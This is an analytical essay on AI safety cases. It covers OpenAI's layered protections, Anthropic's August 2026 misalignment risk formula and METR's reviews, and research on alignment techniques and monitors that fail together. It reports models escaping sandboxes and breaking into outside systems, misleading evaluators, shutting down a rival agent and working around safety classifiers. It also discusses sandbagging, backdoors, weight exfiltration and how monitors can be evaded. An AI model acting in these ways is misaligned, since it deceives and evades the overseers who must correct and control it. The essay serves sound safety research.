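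Some of the guidelines protect one layer from failures in another. Having a partly trained model try to break out of the sandbox tests how well containment works after alignment has failed. OpenAI also recommends that the automated graders that score the model during training should not see its written reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that pleases the graders, and monitors could no longer rely on that reasoning as evidence. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress, because evaluation awareness could make several layers fail together.

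Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express mentions a limit on the combined risk, or a test in which developers switch off one layer to see whether the others are still enough. OpenAI presents the guidelines as initial and acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its stronger reply, as 卜 reports, is that it wants a plan ready to pause all affected runs immediately if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case. The remaining layers then have to hold only until the pause, which is much easier than holding for the rest of the run.

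### Four layers and three stages

In November, OpenAI extended this approach to the use of its models, with four layers, which are alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions, and monitoring. Alignment belongs to the propensity leg and the other three to the safeguard leg. Inability is not a layer, but capability determines how strong the layers must be, because OpenAI asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

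The layers that matter most change as a model moves from research to internal use at OpenAI, and then to public use. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese report on the November document, gives the details for internal use.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed environments without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Much of the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring |
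| External deployment | Customers' systems, in some products their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls |

OpenAI says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it restricts what models can access and do. These restrictions are practical because a model in training rarely needs the live internet. But an employee who asks a model to fix real software has to give it access to real systems, and each permission makes the sandbox less protective.

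Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Larch accepts at most a 0.1% chance at each stage that its model causes a catastrophe by acting on its own. During training, Larch knows little about the model's disposition, so it assumes the model will attempt harm and needs safeguards that would fail at most 0.1% of the time. When employees start using the model with access to code and messages, the safeguards might fail 5% of the time, so Larch needs evidence that the chance of an attempt is at most 2%. If the safeguards would fail 20% of the time on customers' machines, the chance of an attempt has to be at most 0.5%.

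Larch could not get that evidence from audits alone. If the model does a million tasks a year, a 2% chance of any attempt in that year means about one attempt in every 50 million tasks. To show such a low rate with 95% confidence, Larch would need about 150 million tests with no failures. It would also need some understanding of why the model behaves well, and confidence that its behaviour in the sealed environment carries over when it has real access.

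OpenAI decides whether a model's protections are sufficient in a safety review, which the model must pass before it moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also examine the decision. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. These reviews can stop a release. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. But to judge whether the protections were sufficient, an outsider would need to know what level of risk the reviewers accept and which layers they considered.

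Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical agent had access to code and messages, much like a model in OpenAI's internal deployment. They based its safety case on control and used alignment evidence as a supplement, whereas OpenAI leans more on alignment during internal deployment. OpenAI may have better alignment evidence than anyone had in 2024, but such evidence can still mislead. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that its existing evaluations had not captured those failures. The company paused access, built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Because few people were using the model, OpenAI could fix the problem before a wider release, but it had already admitted the model to internal use partly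 on the strength of that alignment evidence.

### When one layer has failed

OpenAI has evidence that one layer can catch another's failure. In September 2026, alignment and containment both failed when a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the live internet. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

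OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. This is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it expanded the monitoring, and agents that knew about the new monitors might have behaved differently.

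Monitoring is useful only if someone can stop the model in time. OpenAI has built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system should keep working when other systems fail, and it stops all output if it goes down itself. Deciding to intervene takes longer. Help Net Security reports that in August OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and gave staff another 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false before they had to pause the activity. On those targets, monitoring can make up for a failed sandbox if the harm takes more than about an hour to develop, but not if a model could do serious damage in ten minutes.

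The evidence also shows only that monitoring can work after containment fails. OpenAI would need different tests to show that containment works after monitoring fails. Its red-teaming of the sandboxes helps with this if the attacking models are as capable as the model in question. Past incidents are also a biased sample, because OpenAI's records would not include an incident that every layer missed unless someone else reported it.

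OpenAI's best reply is that it does not rely on the surviving layers alone. The September breach led to an 11-day stop, which gave people time to repair the containment. This reply works as long as at least one layer detects the failure and people can still understand what happened. Both conditions may become harder to meet, since OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. The sandboxes and monitors would then depend on the models that maintain them being aligned.

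## How Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combines the three legs

In its 186-page risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic gave the most explicit combined argument that a developer has published. It tried to estimate the overall risk by splitting the expected harm from misaligned models into parts, writing each part as a product of factors, and defending a verbal grade for nearly every factor. OpenAI has described its layers of protection but has not published how they combine into an overall level of risk.

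Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Only the misalignment section uses the formula. It describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July and concentrates on the two most capable, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. Staff still used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Not releasing Model 2 therefore removes little of the danger, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm more likely from internal use than from customers' use.

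### From a practice run to a formula

Anthropic's company-wide safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, at first mainly addressed the risk of people misusing the models. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk from the models themselves in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the policy might later create. They concluded that the models in use that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

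Anthropic (2025) argued partly from inability, describing Claude Opus 4 as unreliable on complex tasks and weak at deception, though it did not think such general points were sufficient on their own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also claimed that its conclusion would apply to future models within a specified scope.

By February 2026 the argument had numbered claims. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 contains these:

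- Anthropic had reasons to expect a safe model before testing it, namely its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a coherently or subtly misaligned model.
- The alignment assessment found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts.
- The model could not undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks.

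Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which also covered other threats, used the same claims about prior expectations and the alignment assessment. These are propensity arguments. The claim about undermining the assessment is an inability argument, and it supports the reliability of the evidence behind the propensity arguments.

The August report keeps this material but rearranges it. The expectations and the assessment become four sub-claims of a single claim about unnoticed misalignment. The claim about the model's inability moves from third place to first. In February it concerned only the alignment assessment, but it now covers all the oversight that Anthropic relies on, including the monitoring meant to stop a misaligned model in use. It therefore supports both the propensity leg and the safeguard leg.

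### Eight pathways to harm

The threat in this section is a model that uses its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Altering the results of safety research would be enough, even if the model did not cause the catastrophe itself.

Anthropic names eight pathways. A model could quietly put less than full effort into safety research in general, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, or it could undermine particular projects. It could help a future misaligned model by planting backdoors in code or poisoning training data. It could copy its own weights to outside computers and operate there, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

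### The formula

Anthropic deals separately with harm through pathways missing from the list and with misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. The rest is misalignment that emerges naturally from training and leads to harm through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic divides it into three kinds:

- known misalignment, which Anthropic has already observed;
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations;
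- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations, for example only when the model was helping to train its successor.

The expected harm from each kind is a product:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

The total is the sum of the three products, plus the two parts that Anthropic treats separately. Strong propensity evidence about one kind of misalignment can make up for weak safeguards against that kind, but not against the others. For example, excellent evidence about pervasive misalignment does not reduce the estimated harm from a model that misbehaves only in rare situations.

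Balesni and colleagues' formula begins with the probability that a model can scheme, while Anthropic's has no factor for ability. In Anthropic's formula, the probability that misalignment occurs depends on the model's propensity, and the unmitigated share depends on safeguards. Ability affects the harm factor, but it matters mainly in Claim 1, which is outside the formula.

### What each claim contributes

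| Claim | Anthropic's grade | Place in the formula | Leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models lack strong covert capabilities | Such capabilities are "unlikely" | None; it supports most other claims | Inability |
| 2. Known misalignment does little harm | Expected harm is "low" | Harm, for known misalignment | Propensity |
| 3. No unknown severe pervasive misalignment | It is "very unlikely" | Probability, for unknown pervasive misalignment | Propensity |
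| 4. Little harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is "low" | Probability and harm together, for that kind | Propensity, with some inability |
| 5. Mitigations work against known and context-dependent misalignment | "Likely" | Unmitigated share, for both kinds | Safeguard |
| 6. Mitigations work against unknown pervasive misalignment | "Somewhat likely" | Unmitigated share, for that kind | Safeguard |
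| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | "Sufficient" | Harm through other pathways | None |
| 8. Little risk from engineered misalignment | "Low" | Harm from engineered misalignment | Safeguard, plus the motives of people |

Known misalignment has a high probability because Anthropic has already seen it, so the risk it poses can be small only if the harm is low or the mitigations are good. Under Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen comes from models trying too hard to do well at a task, with no sign of a hidden purpose. It cautions that diffuse sandbagging is inherently difficult to detect, and that when the report came out it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during AISI's cyber testing.

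Claim 3 is the most important propensity claim. Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for it, and grades each of them lower than the claim as a whole:

- Earlier models had similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment, which makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
- Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, and their misbehaviour was easy to see. This makes unnoticed misalignment "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic became less confident of it after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.
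- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced such misalignment, since it would probably have shown up during training.
- The alignment assessment gave misalignment many opportunities to appear, and Anthropic believes the assessment is robust to evaluation awareness. This again makes it "unlikely".

Four moderately good lines of evidence can together justify a conclusion of "very unlikely" if each one adds something new, but these four overlap. Each depends to some degree on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed a misaligned model.

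Claim 4 repeats these arguments with less confidence, because Anthropic has fewer chances to see misalignment that appears only in rare situations. Anthropic also lists everything a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight pathways, and concludes that current models are not capable enough. This is the closest the section comes to an ordinary inability leg, though it is more like a rule of thumb than a test result.

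### Detection through repetition

Most of Claim 5 is about reversible harm from models that Anthropic's own staff use. The argument has four steps. A model that does harmful things will probably do them many times. Many of those actions will happen where Anthropic is monitoring. The monitoring will probably catch at least one of them, and Anthropic will then be able to limit the damage.

Mediocre monitoring can work well when a model repeats harmful actions. Suppose 80% of Larch's internal use is monitored and the monitors notice 30% of the harmful actions there, so each harmful action has a 24% chance of detection. If the model takes ten harmful actions and the chances are independent, Larch has a 94% chance of catching it, because 0.76^10 is about 0.06. But if the model takes only one, the chance is only 24%, and a model that can tell which systems Larch monitors could reduce it to almost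 nothing.

Repetition helps much less with irreversible harm, such as a model copying its weights to an outside server, because one success may be enough. Larch would need controls that block such actions. Anthropic's controls include security for the model weights, sandboxes, classifiers that stop certain actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. Anthropic still grades mitigation as "likely" for these threats. It grades mitigation as only "somewhat likely" for harm through customers' use, but expects less harm there because customers use the models less, and more conservatively, than its own staff do.

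Diffuse sandbagging fits the chain badly. Anthropic argues that this kind of sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that staff might catch it. But under Claim 2 Anthropic concedes that sandbagging is hard to detect, so the argument has to depend mainly on the harm being small.

Claim 6 is the weakest of the mitigation claims. Anthropic treats unknown pervasive misalignment as the worst case, and relies more on it being very unlikely than on being able to contain it.

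The two remaining claims cover what the formula leaves out. For Claim 7, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and has an answer for each pathway. That shows diligence, but it can't show that the list of pathways is complete, which is the problem Goemans and colleagues identified for cyberattacks. For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it is difficult to plant a backdoor that survives training and escapes detection, and that few people would have a motive to engineer a catastrophe. The argument about motive is weak, because someone could make a model secretly loyal to them for purely selfish reasons.

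### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Covert capabilities are a model's ability to secretly and deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain it. Having them would not make a model misaligned or cause harm, so Claim 1 determines how far the evidence for the factors can be trusted rather than supplying a factor.

Many of the other claims rely on absence of evidence. Anthropic has seen no covert misalignment in the known cases, no pervasive misalignment in earlier models, and none in the alignment assessment. Each of these is good evidence only if a misaligned model would have given itself away. The mitigation claims have the same weakness, because they assume that the model can't evade the monitors meant to catch it.

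Some of the evidence would still hold if Claim 1 were false. Blocking controls on the weights do not rely on noticing suspicious reasoning, though a model skilled enough to deceive monitors might also get past those controls. Experiments on how misalignment arises in training would keep some of their value. If earlier models were too weak to hide anything, their clean record would still be genuine, but it would be weaker evidence about a successor that could. The first limitation the section lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

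METR's outside test of Anthropic's monitoring supports the same conclusion. A researcher acting in place of a model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes (METR, 2026). The safeguards therefore work well against models that have to think in writing but poorly against a model that can plan an attack without leaving a trace.

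### The formula with numbers

Anthropic uses words rather than numbers, so the following figures are invented. Suppose Larch uses the same formula, on a scale where 100 is the harm from a pervasively misaligned model that nobody stops.

Before testing, Larch thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is pervasively misaligned. If Claim 1 is true, the alignment assessment would catch 95% of such models, and all aligned models would pass. A model that passes then has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned, which is 0.2 × 0.05 divided by (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8). If Claim 1 is false and the assessment would catch only 10% of misaligned models, a model that passes with the same test results has an 18% chance of being misaligned.

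| Kind of misalignment | If Claim 1 is true | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.012 × 100 × 0.4 = 0.48 | 0.18 × 100 × 0.9 = 16.2 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.3 × 20 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Total | 0.58 | 19.45 |

In the example, expected harm is about 34 times higher if Claim 1 is false, because Larch's tests and monitors become less useful and a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. The example does not assume that a model with covert capabilities is more likely to be misaligned.

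Larch doesn't know whether Claim 1 is true. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is false, which seems a fair reading of "unlikely", its overall expected harm is 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 19.45, or about 2.5. Roughly four-fifths of that comes from the column where Claim 1 is false. Halving the chance that Claim 1 is false would reduce the total by nearly 40%, while halving the unmitigated share everywhere in the column where it is true would reduce the total by only about a tenth.

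Larch could also underestimate expected harm by averaging each factor before multiplying. For pervasive misalignment, the average probability is 2.9% and the average unmitigated share is 45%, which gives an expected harm of 1.3. The correct figure is 2.1, because misalignment goes unnoticed in the same cases where mitigation fails. Giving each factor a separate verbal grade can lead to the same mistake, unless whoever assigns the overall rating corrects for it.

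### Why the rating rose

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In an April update about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still called the risk very low, but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. By June, Anthropic already described the risk as low in the system card for Mythos 5 and its public counterpart Fable 5, and noted that Fable 5's general release had opened new pathways to harm.

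ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade press article, attributes the August change to the behaviour of models under test. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get around the restrictions of test environments, and shut down a rival agent in an experiment with several competing agents. Cyber evaluations also contributed by raising concern that models could make their actions harder for monitors to see. ITmedia stresses that the test conditions were extreme and controlled. Its account needs some caution because it describes covert capability as an ability that ordinary benchmarks fail to reveal, which is not what Anthropic means by the term.

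Anthropic also acknowledges that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Both ratings can be reasonable if the evidence has mostly changed how sure Anthropic is of Claim 1. In Larch's example, raising the chance that Claim 1 is false from 2% to 10% increases expected harm from about 1.0 to 2.5, even if nobody has observed any harm. But readers cannot tell from a verbal rating how much the risk rose, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would stop using a model.

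The other limitations Anthropic lists are defeaters for particular claims. Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken the inference from earlier models. Axios reports that the performance jump to Model 2 was not like the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so that inference is probably safer for Model 2 than it was for the first Mythos model. Evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes, which would make the alignment assessment less informative. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which would undermine Claim 4.

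The section also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. This review might catch errors of reasoning, but it is poor evidence on whether Claude is misaligned, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the assessment.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot, with varying access. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, because Anthropic revised it between February and March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR (2026) was more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR cited its own findings on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's, and thought Anthropic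 had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

The review most relevant to the formula, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, came out on 20 October. The reviewers describe their work as "relatively lightweight", and they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarises METR's verdict as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

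This agreement is useful, but it is not a second leg. Reviewers who read only the report can check whether its claims support its conclusion, but not whether the tests behind Claim 1 were any good or whether Anthropic overlooked something in the logs. If Anthropic's evidence is misleading, it will mislead them too. In another post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi called the August report a moderately positive update, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

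METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review concerns a different section, but it shows that a reviewer can accept the overall rating and still dispute an underlying claim.

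ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that Anthropic's extensive redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up too. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the pace of progress and its position under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

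### Objections about detection

The strongest outside evidence against Claim 5 is that Anthropic was slow to notice serious misbehaviour. In several cyber evaluations, Claude models broke into real third-party systems. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives notes that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The office doubts that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught these incidents. The delay was in fact longer than three months, because Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic identified after finding transcripts in August that its first search had missed.

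These failures were in the middle of the chain. The models left evidence, but Anthropic either wasn't looking at it or did not recognise it in time. The Next Web reports another gap in coverage, from the August report's chapter on biological weapons. Anthropic's filters against help with such weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An estimate of how much harmful activity the monitors would catch has to allow for safeguards that Anthropic wrongly thinks are running.

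The letter also pressed Anthropic for evidence beyond transcripts. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor reading this reasoning might judge the action an honest mistake. Anthropic identified biased reasoning and recklessness across the incidents, and considers them more serious than the similar behaviour described in its earlier system cards. These findings weaken Claim 2, which depends on known misalignment doing little harm, more than they weaken Claim 1, because models hiding their intentions would be unlikely to write them down.

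Anthropic responded mainly by searching many more transcripts, about 481 million in total. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence about unauthorised internet access, which the first stage looked for. It is much weaker evidence about quiet sabotage of safety research, which needs no internet connection. Claude carried out the second stage, so the result depends partly on Claude reliably reviewing the behaviour of Claude models. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend.

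In September, the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 kept the risk from misalignment at "low". Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on automated tests of its behaviour, but it still sometimes worked around safety classifiers to finish a task.

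## The objection that the legs are counted but their dependence is not examined

Anthropic's August report at least identifies the claim that most of its other claims depend on, which critics of frontier AI safety cases think is unusual. A developer typically lists an inability argument, some safeguards and some evidence of good behaviour, and readers assume that each would hold if the others failed. A developer that claims this redundancy should have to show it, just as it has to show that its capability tests were hard enough.

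### Two meanings of "independent"

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable patterns for safety arguments, two of which rely on independence. In a "barrier argument", the developer shows that several independent safeguards exist, so that human review remains if an automated filter fails. In a "layered" argument, the data, the model and the company's governance each independently meet their own criteria and together make the system safe.

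In the layered pattern, "independently" means only that each layer passes its own test, so the layers could still all fail for the same reason. Larch could test its refusals, filters and reviewers separately, all with attacks written in English, and a customer writing in Welsh could then get past all three. The barrier pattern needs a stronger kind of independence, in which the reviewers are no more likely to fail when the filter fails. Whether Larch has this independence depends on how it chooses what the reviewers read. If they see only the conversations that the filter flags, they miss everything the filter misses. If they also read a random sample, they have some chance of catching its mistakes.

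### Alignment techniques that fail together

The most direct study of shared failures concerns the propensity leg. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether different techniques for making a model well behaved fail under the same conditions. They knew of no earlier work devoted to the question. They note that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, the ten give worse protection than one technique that fails 1% of the time.

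They examine seven conditions that might give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

- safety costs more than developers are willing or able to pay, usually in lost performance;
- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to fake agreement with human goals;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
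- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours what they rate highly | Five: all but cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the outputs against written principles | Six: all but cost |
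| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which should end up better than its supervisor | Six: all but cost |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | Five: all but faked agreement, with cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Two: faked agreement, generalisation |
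| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | Two: cost, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | One: cost, with capability and collusion unclear |

Dung and Mai's table marks a failure in 27 of the 49 combinations. In the text, they also describe iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, and count extreme capability against Scientist AI. Including these would bring the total to 30.

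The overlap is worst among the techniques that developers can most easily use. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation all fit into today's training methods, and all three fail under the same five conditions. Combining them helps only against collusion, which human feedback avoids because it involves no second model. Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair, since only dangerous generalisation causes both to fail. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, but they know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general model.

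They also conclude that an unreliable technique can be worth more than a reliable one. Suppose Larch's existing technique fails 10% of the time. If Larch adds a technique that fails 5% of the time, and only when the existing one also fails, both fail 5% of the time. If it instead adds one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one, both fail 2% of the time.

The count of 27 doesn't measure how likely any of the seven conditions is, and one near-certain condition would matter more than five unlikely ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than on experiments. They do cite one experiment in which techniques failed together. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training together did not remove a backdoor that made a model misbehave when given a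 particular trigger.

Dung and Mai set aside monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently. Their results therefore don't show that the propensity and safeguard legs fail together, but they do suggest that Larch shouldn't count three training methods as three legs. Some of the seven conditions could still affect other legs. Collusion would weaken any safeguard that uses one model to monitor another, and a model that fakes agreement with human goals might also underperform on capability tests.

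### The critique from safety engineering

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, of the University of York, come from the field that gave AI developers the idea of safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* they argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. They mainly object that developers build a model, test it, and call it safe because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aerospace engineers make an engine safe through their decisions throughout development, and treat tests such as simulated bird strikes as one step among many.

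The complaint also matters for dependence, because if all of Larch's legs rest on tests that the same team ran on the same finished model, one bad assumption could undermine them all. Evidence from earlier decisions, such as removing weapons research from the training data, would probably fail for different reasons. The York researchers also object to proposals for separate safety cases for stages such as the first phase of training, because the stages affect each other. Their criticism of the focus on deployment applies less now than when they wrote it, since OpenAI's September guidelines cover training runs and Anthropic's August report covers models that only its staff use.

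In the York researchers' approach, the developer first lists the events that could cause harm, then assesses how likely and how severe each one is, reduces the risk, and records what remains and who accepted it. The top claim in their case study is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument for it is split into two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals, and the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer has to argue that its controls work during development, at deployment and afterwards. Balesni and colleagues' three core arguments all concern what a finished model can do, while the York case study also covers what the developer did to prevent deception before the model was finished.

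However, the York case study does not examine whether the controls at different stages share a weakness. In a shorter example about weapons, a developer cannot remove all the dangerous material from its training data, so it uses human feedback to teach the model to refuse. It then adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering, to catch the requests that still get through. Both methods teach the same model to refuse, so a jailbreak that defeats one could easily defeat the other. The developer could therefore have underestimated its residual risk despite recording it properly.

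An earlier York paper, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), is more useful on this point. It proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that covers the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model, and requires the developer to defend the system's redundancy, diversity and monitoring. Diversity is the usual engineering protection against failures with a common cause. An aircraft can have several differently built components vote on an output, or can switch to a simpler conventional function when an AI component performs badly. On a drone with an AI flight stabiliser, a monitor can stop sudden large commands from reaching the propellers. The monitor doesn't need to work out why the AI gave a command, so it is unlikely to share the AI's mistakes.

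This protection has limits. Habli and colleagues point out that it is hard to check an image classifier while it is running, because the monitor has no correct answer to compare against. A company monitoring an AI agent's research has the same problem. Simple rules can block some actions, such as sending the model's weights to an outside server, but spotting a subtly wrong result may require a monitor nearly as capable as the agent, perhaps trained in much the same way.

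Habli and colleagues also describe a dependence in which an AI system could erode the autonomy of the staff who oversee it. The staff would then be a weaker safeguard, and confidence in the whole safety case may fall. They also warn that a safety case can become a paper exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. A developer runs the same risk if it counts legs without asking how they could fail together.

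### A scheming argument that starts from abilities

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, shows how a missing list of hazards can hide dependence. It examines an inability argument about scheming from a Google DeepMind safety case for using the company's models internally. DeepMind started from the two abilities that a scheming model supposedly needs to cause severe harm, stealth and an understanding of its situation, instead of listing hazards first.

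If both abilities are necessary, showing that a model lacks either one would be enough, so the case appears to have two parallel legs. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that an AI could act faster than its overseers can respond, even if its actions are visible. It could also try huge numbers of configurations until one worked, without understanding its situation. Either pathway would defeat both legs at once. DeepMind also used the same kind of proxy test to show that both abilities were missing, so the two legs share evidence.

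*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the more basic problem of sandbagging. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have a reason to underperform on tests for that awareness, so the inability leg depends on an assumption about the model's propensity to do so. The review concludes that DeepMind has not yet justified the strong conclusion it stated. One of the researchers behind the August paper led this review, so the two criticisms are not independent.

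The August paper's own example, RobotCorp, also left out some pathways at first. The paper's comparison with official British guidance on insider threats showed that the example had not covered an AI influencing employees, helping a malicious employee gain skills, or opening up systems for an outsider. An AI that influenced an employee could defeat several safeguards at once if that employee both reviewed its code and controlled its permissions.

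### Correlated errors in safety research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply the objection to the research behind a safety case. They work at AISI, and Buhl also led one of the standard papers on safety cases, so the warning comes from people who support the general approach. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches whether the next generation is safe. People, and later the agents themselves, combine the results into an overall probability that the next model is scheming.

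Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but the overall assessment could still be badly wrong. Individual results might contain unnoticed errors. Even if every result is sound and its uncertainty is stated correctly, whoever combines them might misjudge how the uncertainties are related. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

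Larch initially puts the chance that its new model is scheming at 20%. A model that isn't scheming would pass the test in every paper. If the papers' shared theory is right, a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass them all. Each paper can therefore correctly report that a scheming model would pass its test 55% of the time. If the model passes all ten tests and Larch treats the papers as independent, it raises 0.55 to the tenth power and concludes that the chance of scheming is about 0.06%. The correct figure is about 2.5%, roughly 40 times higher. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure.

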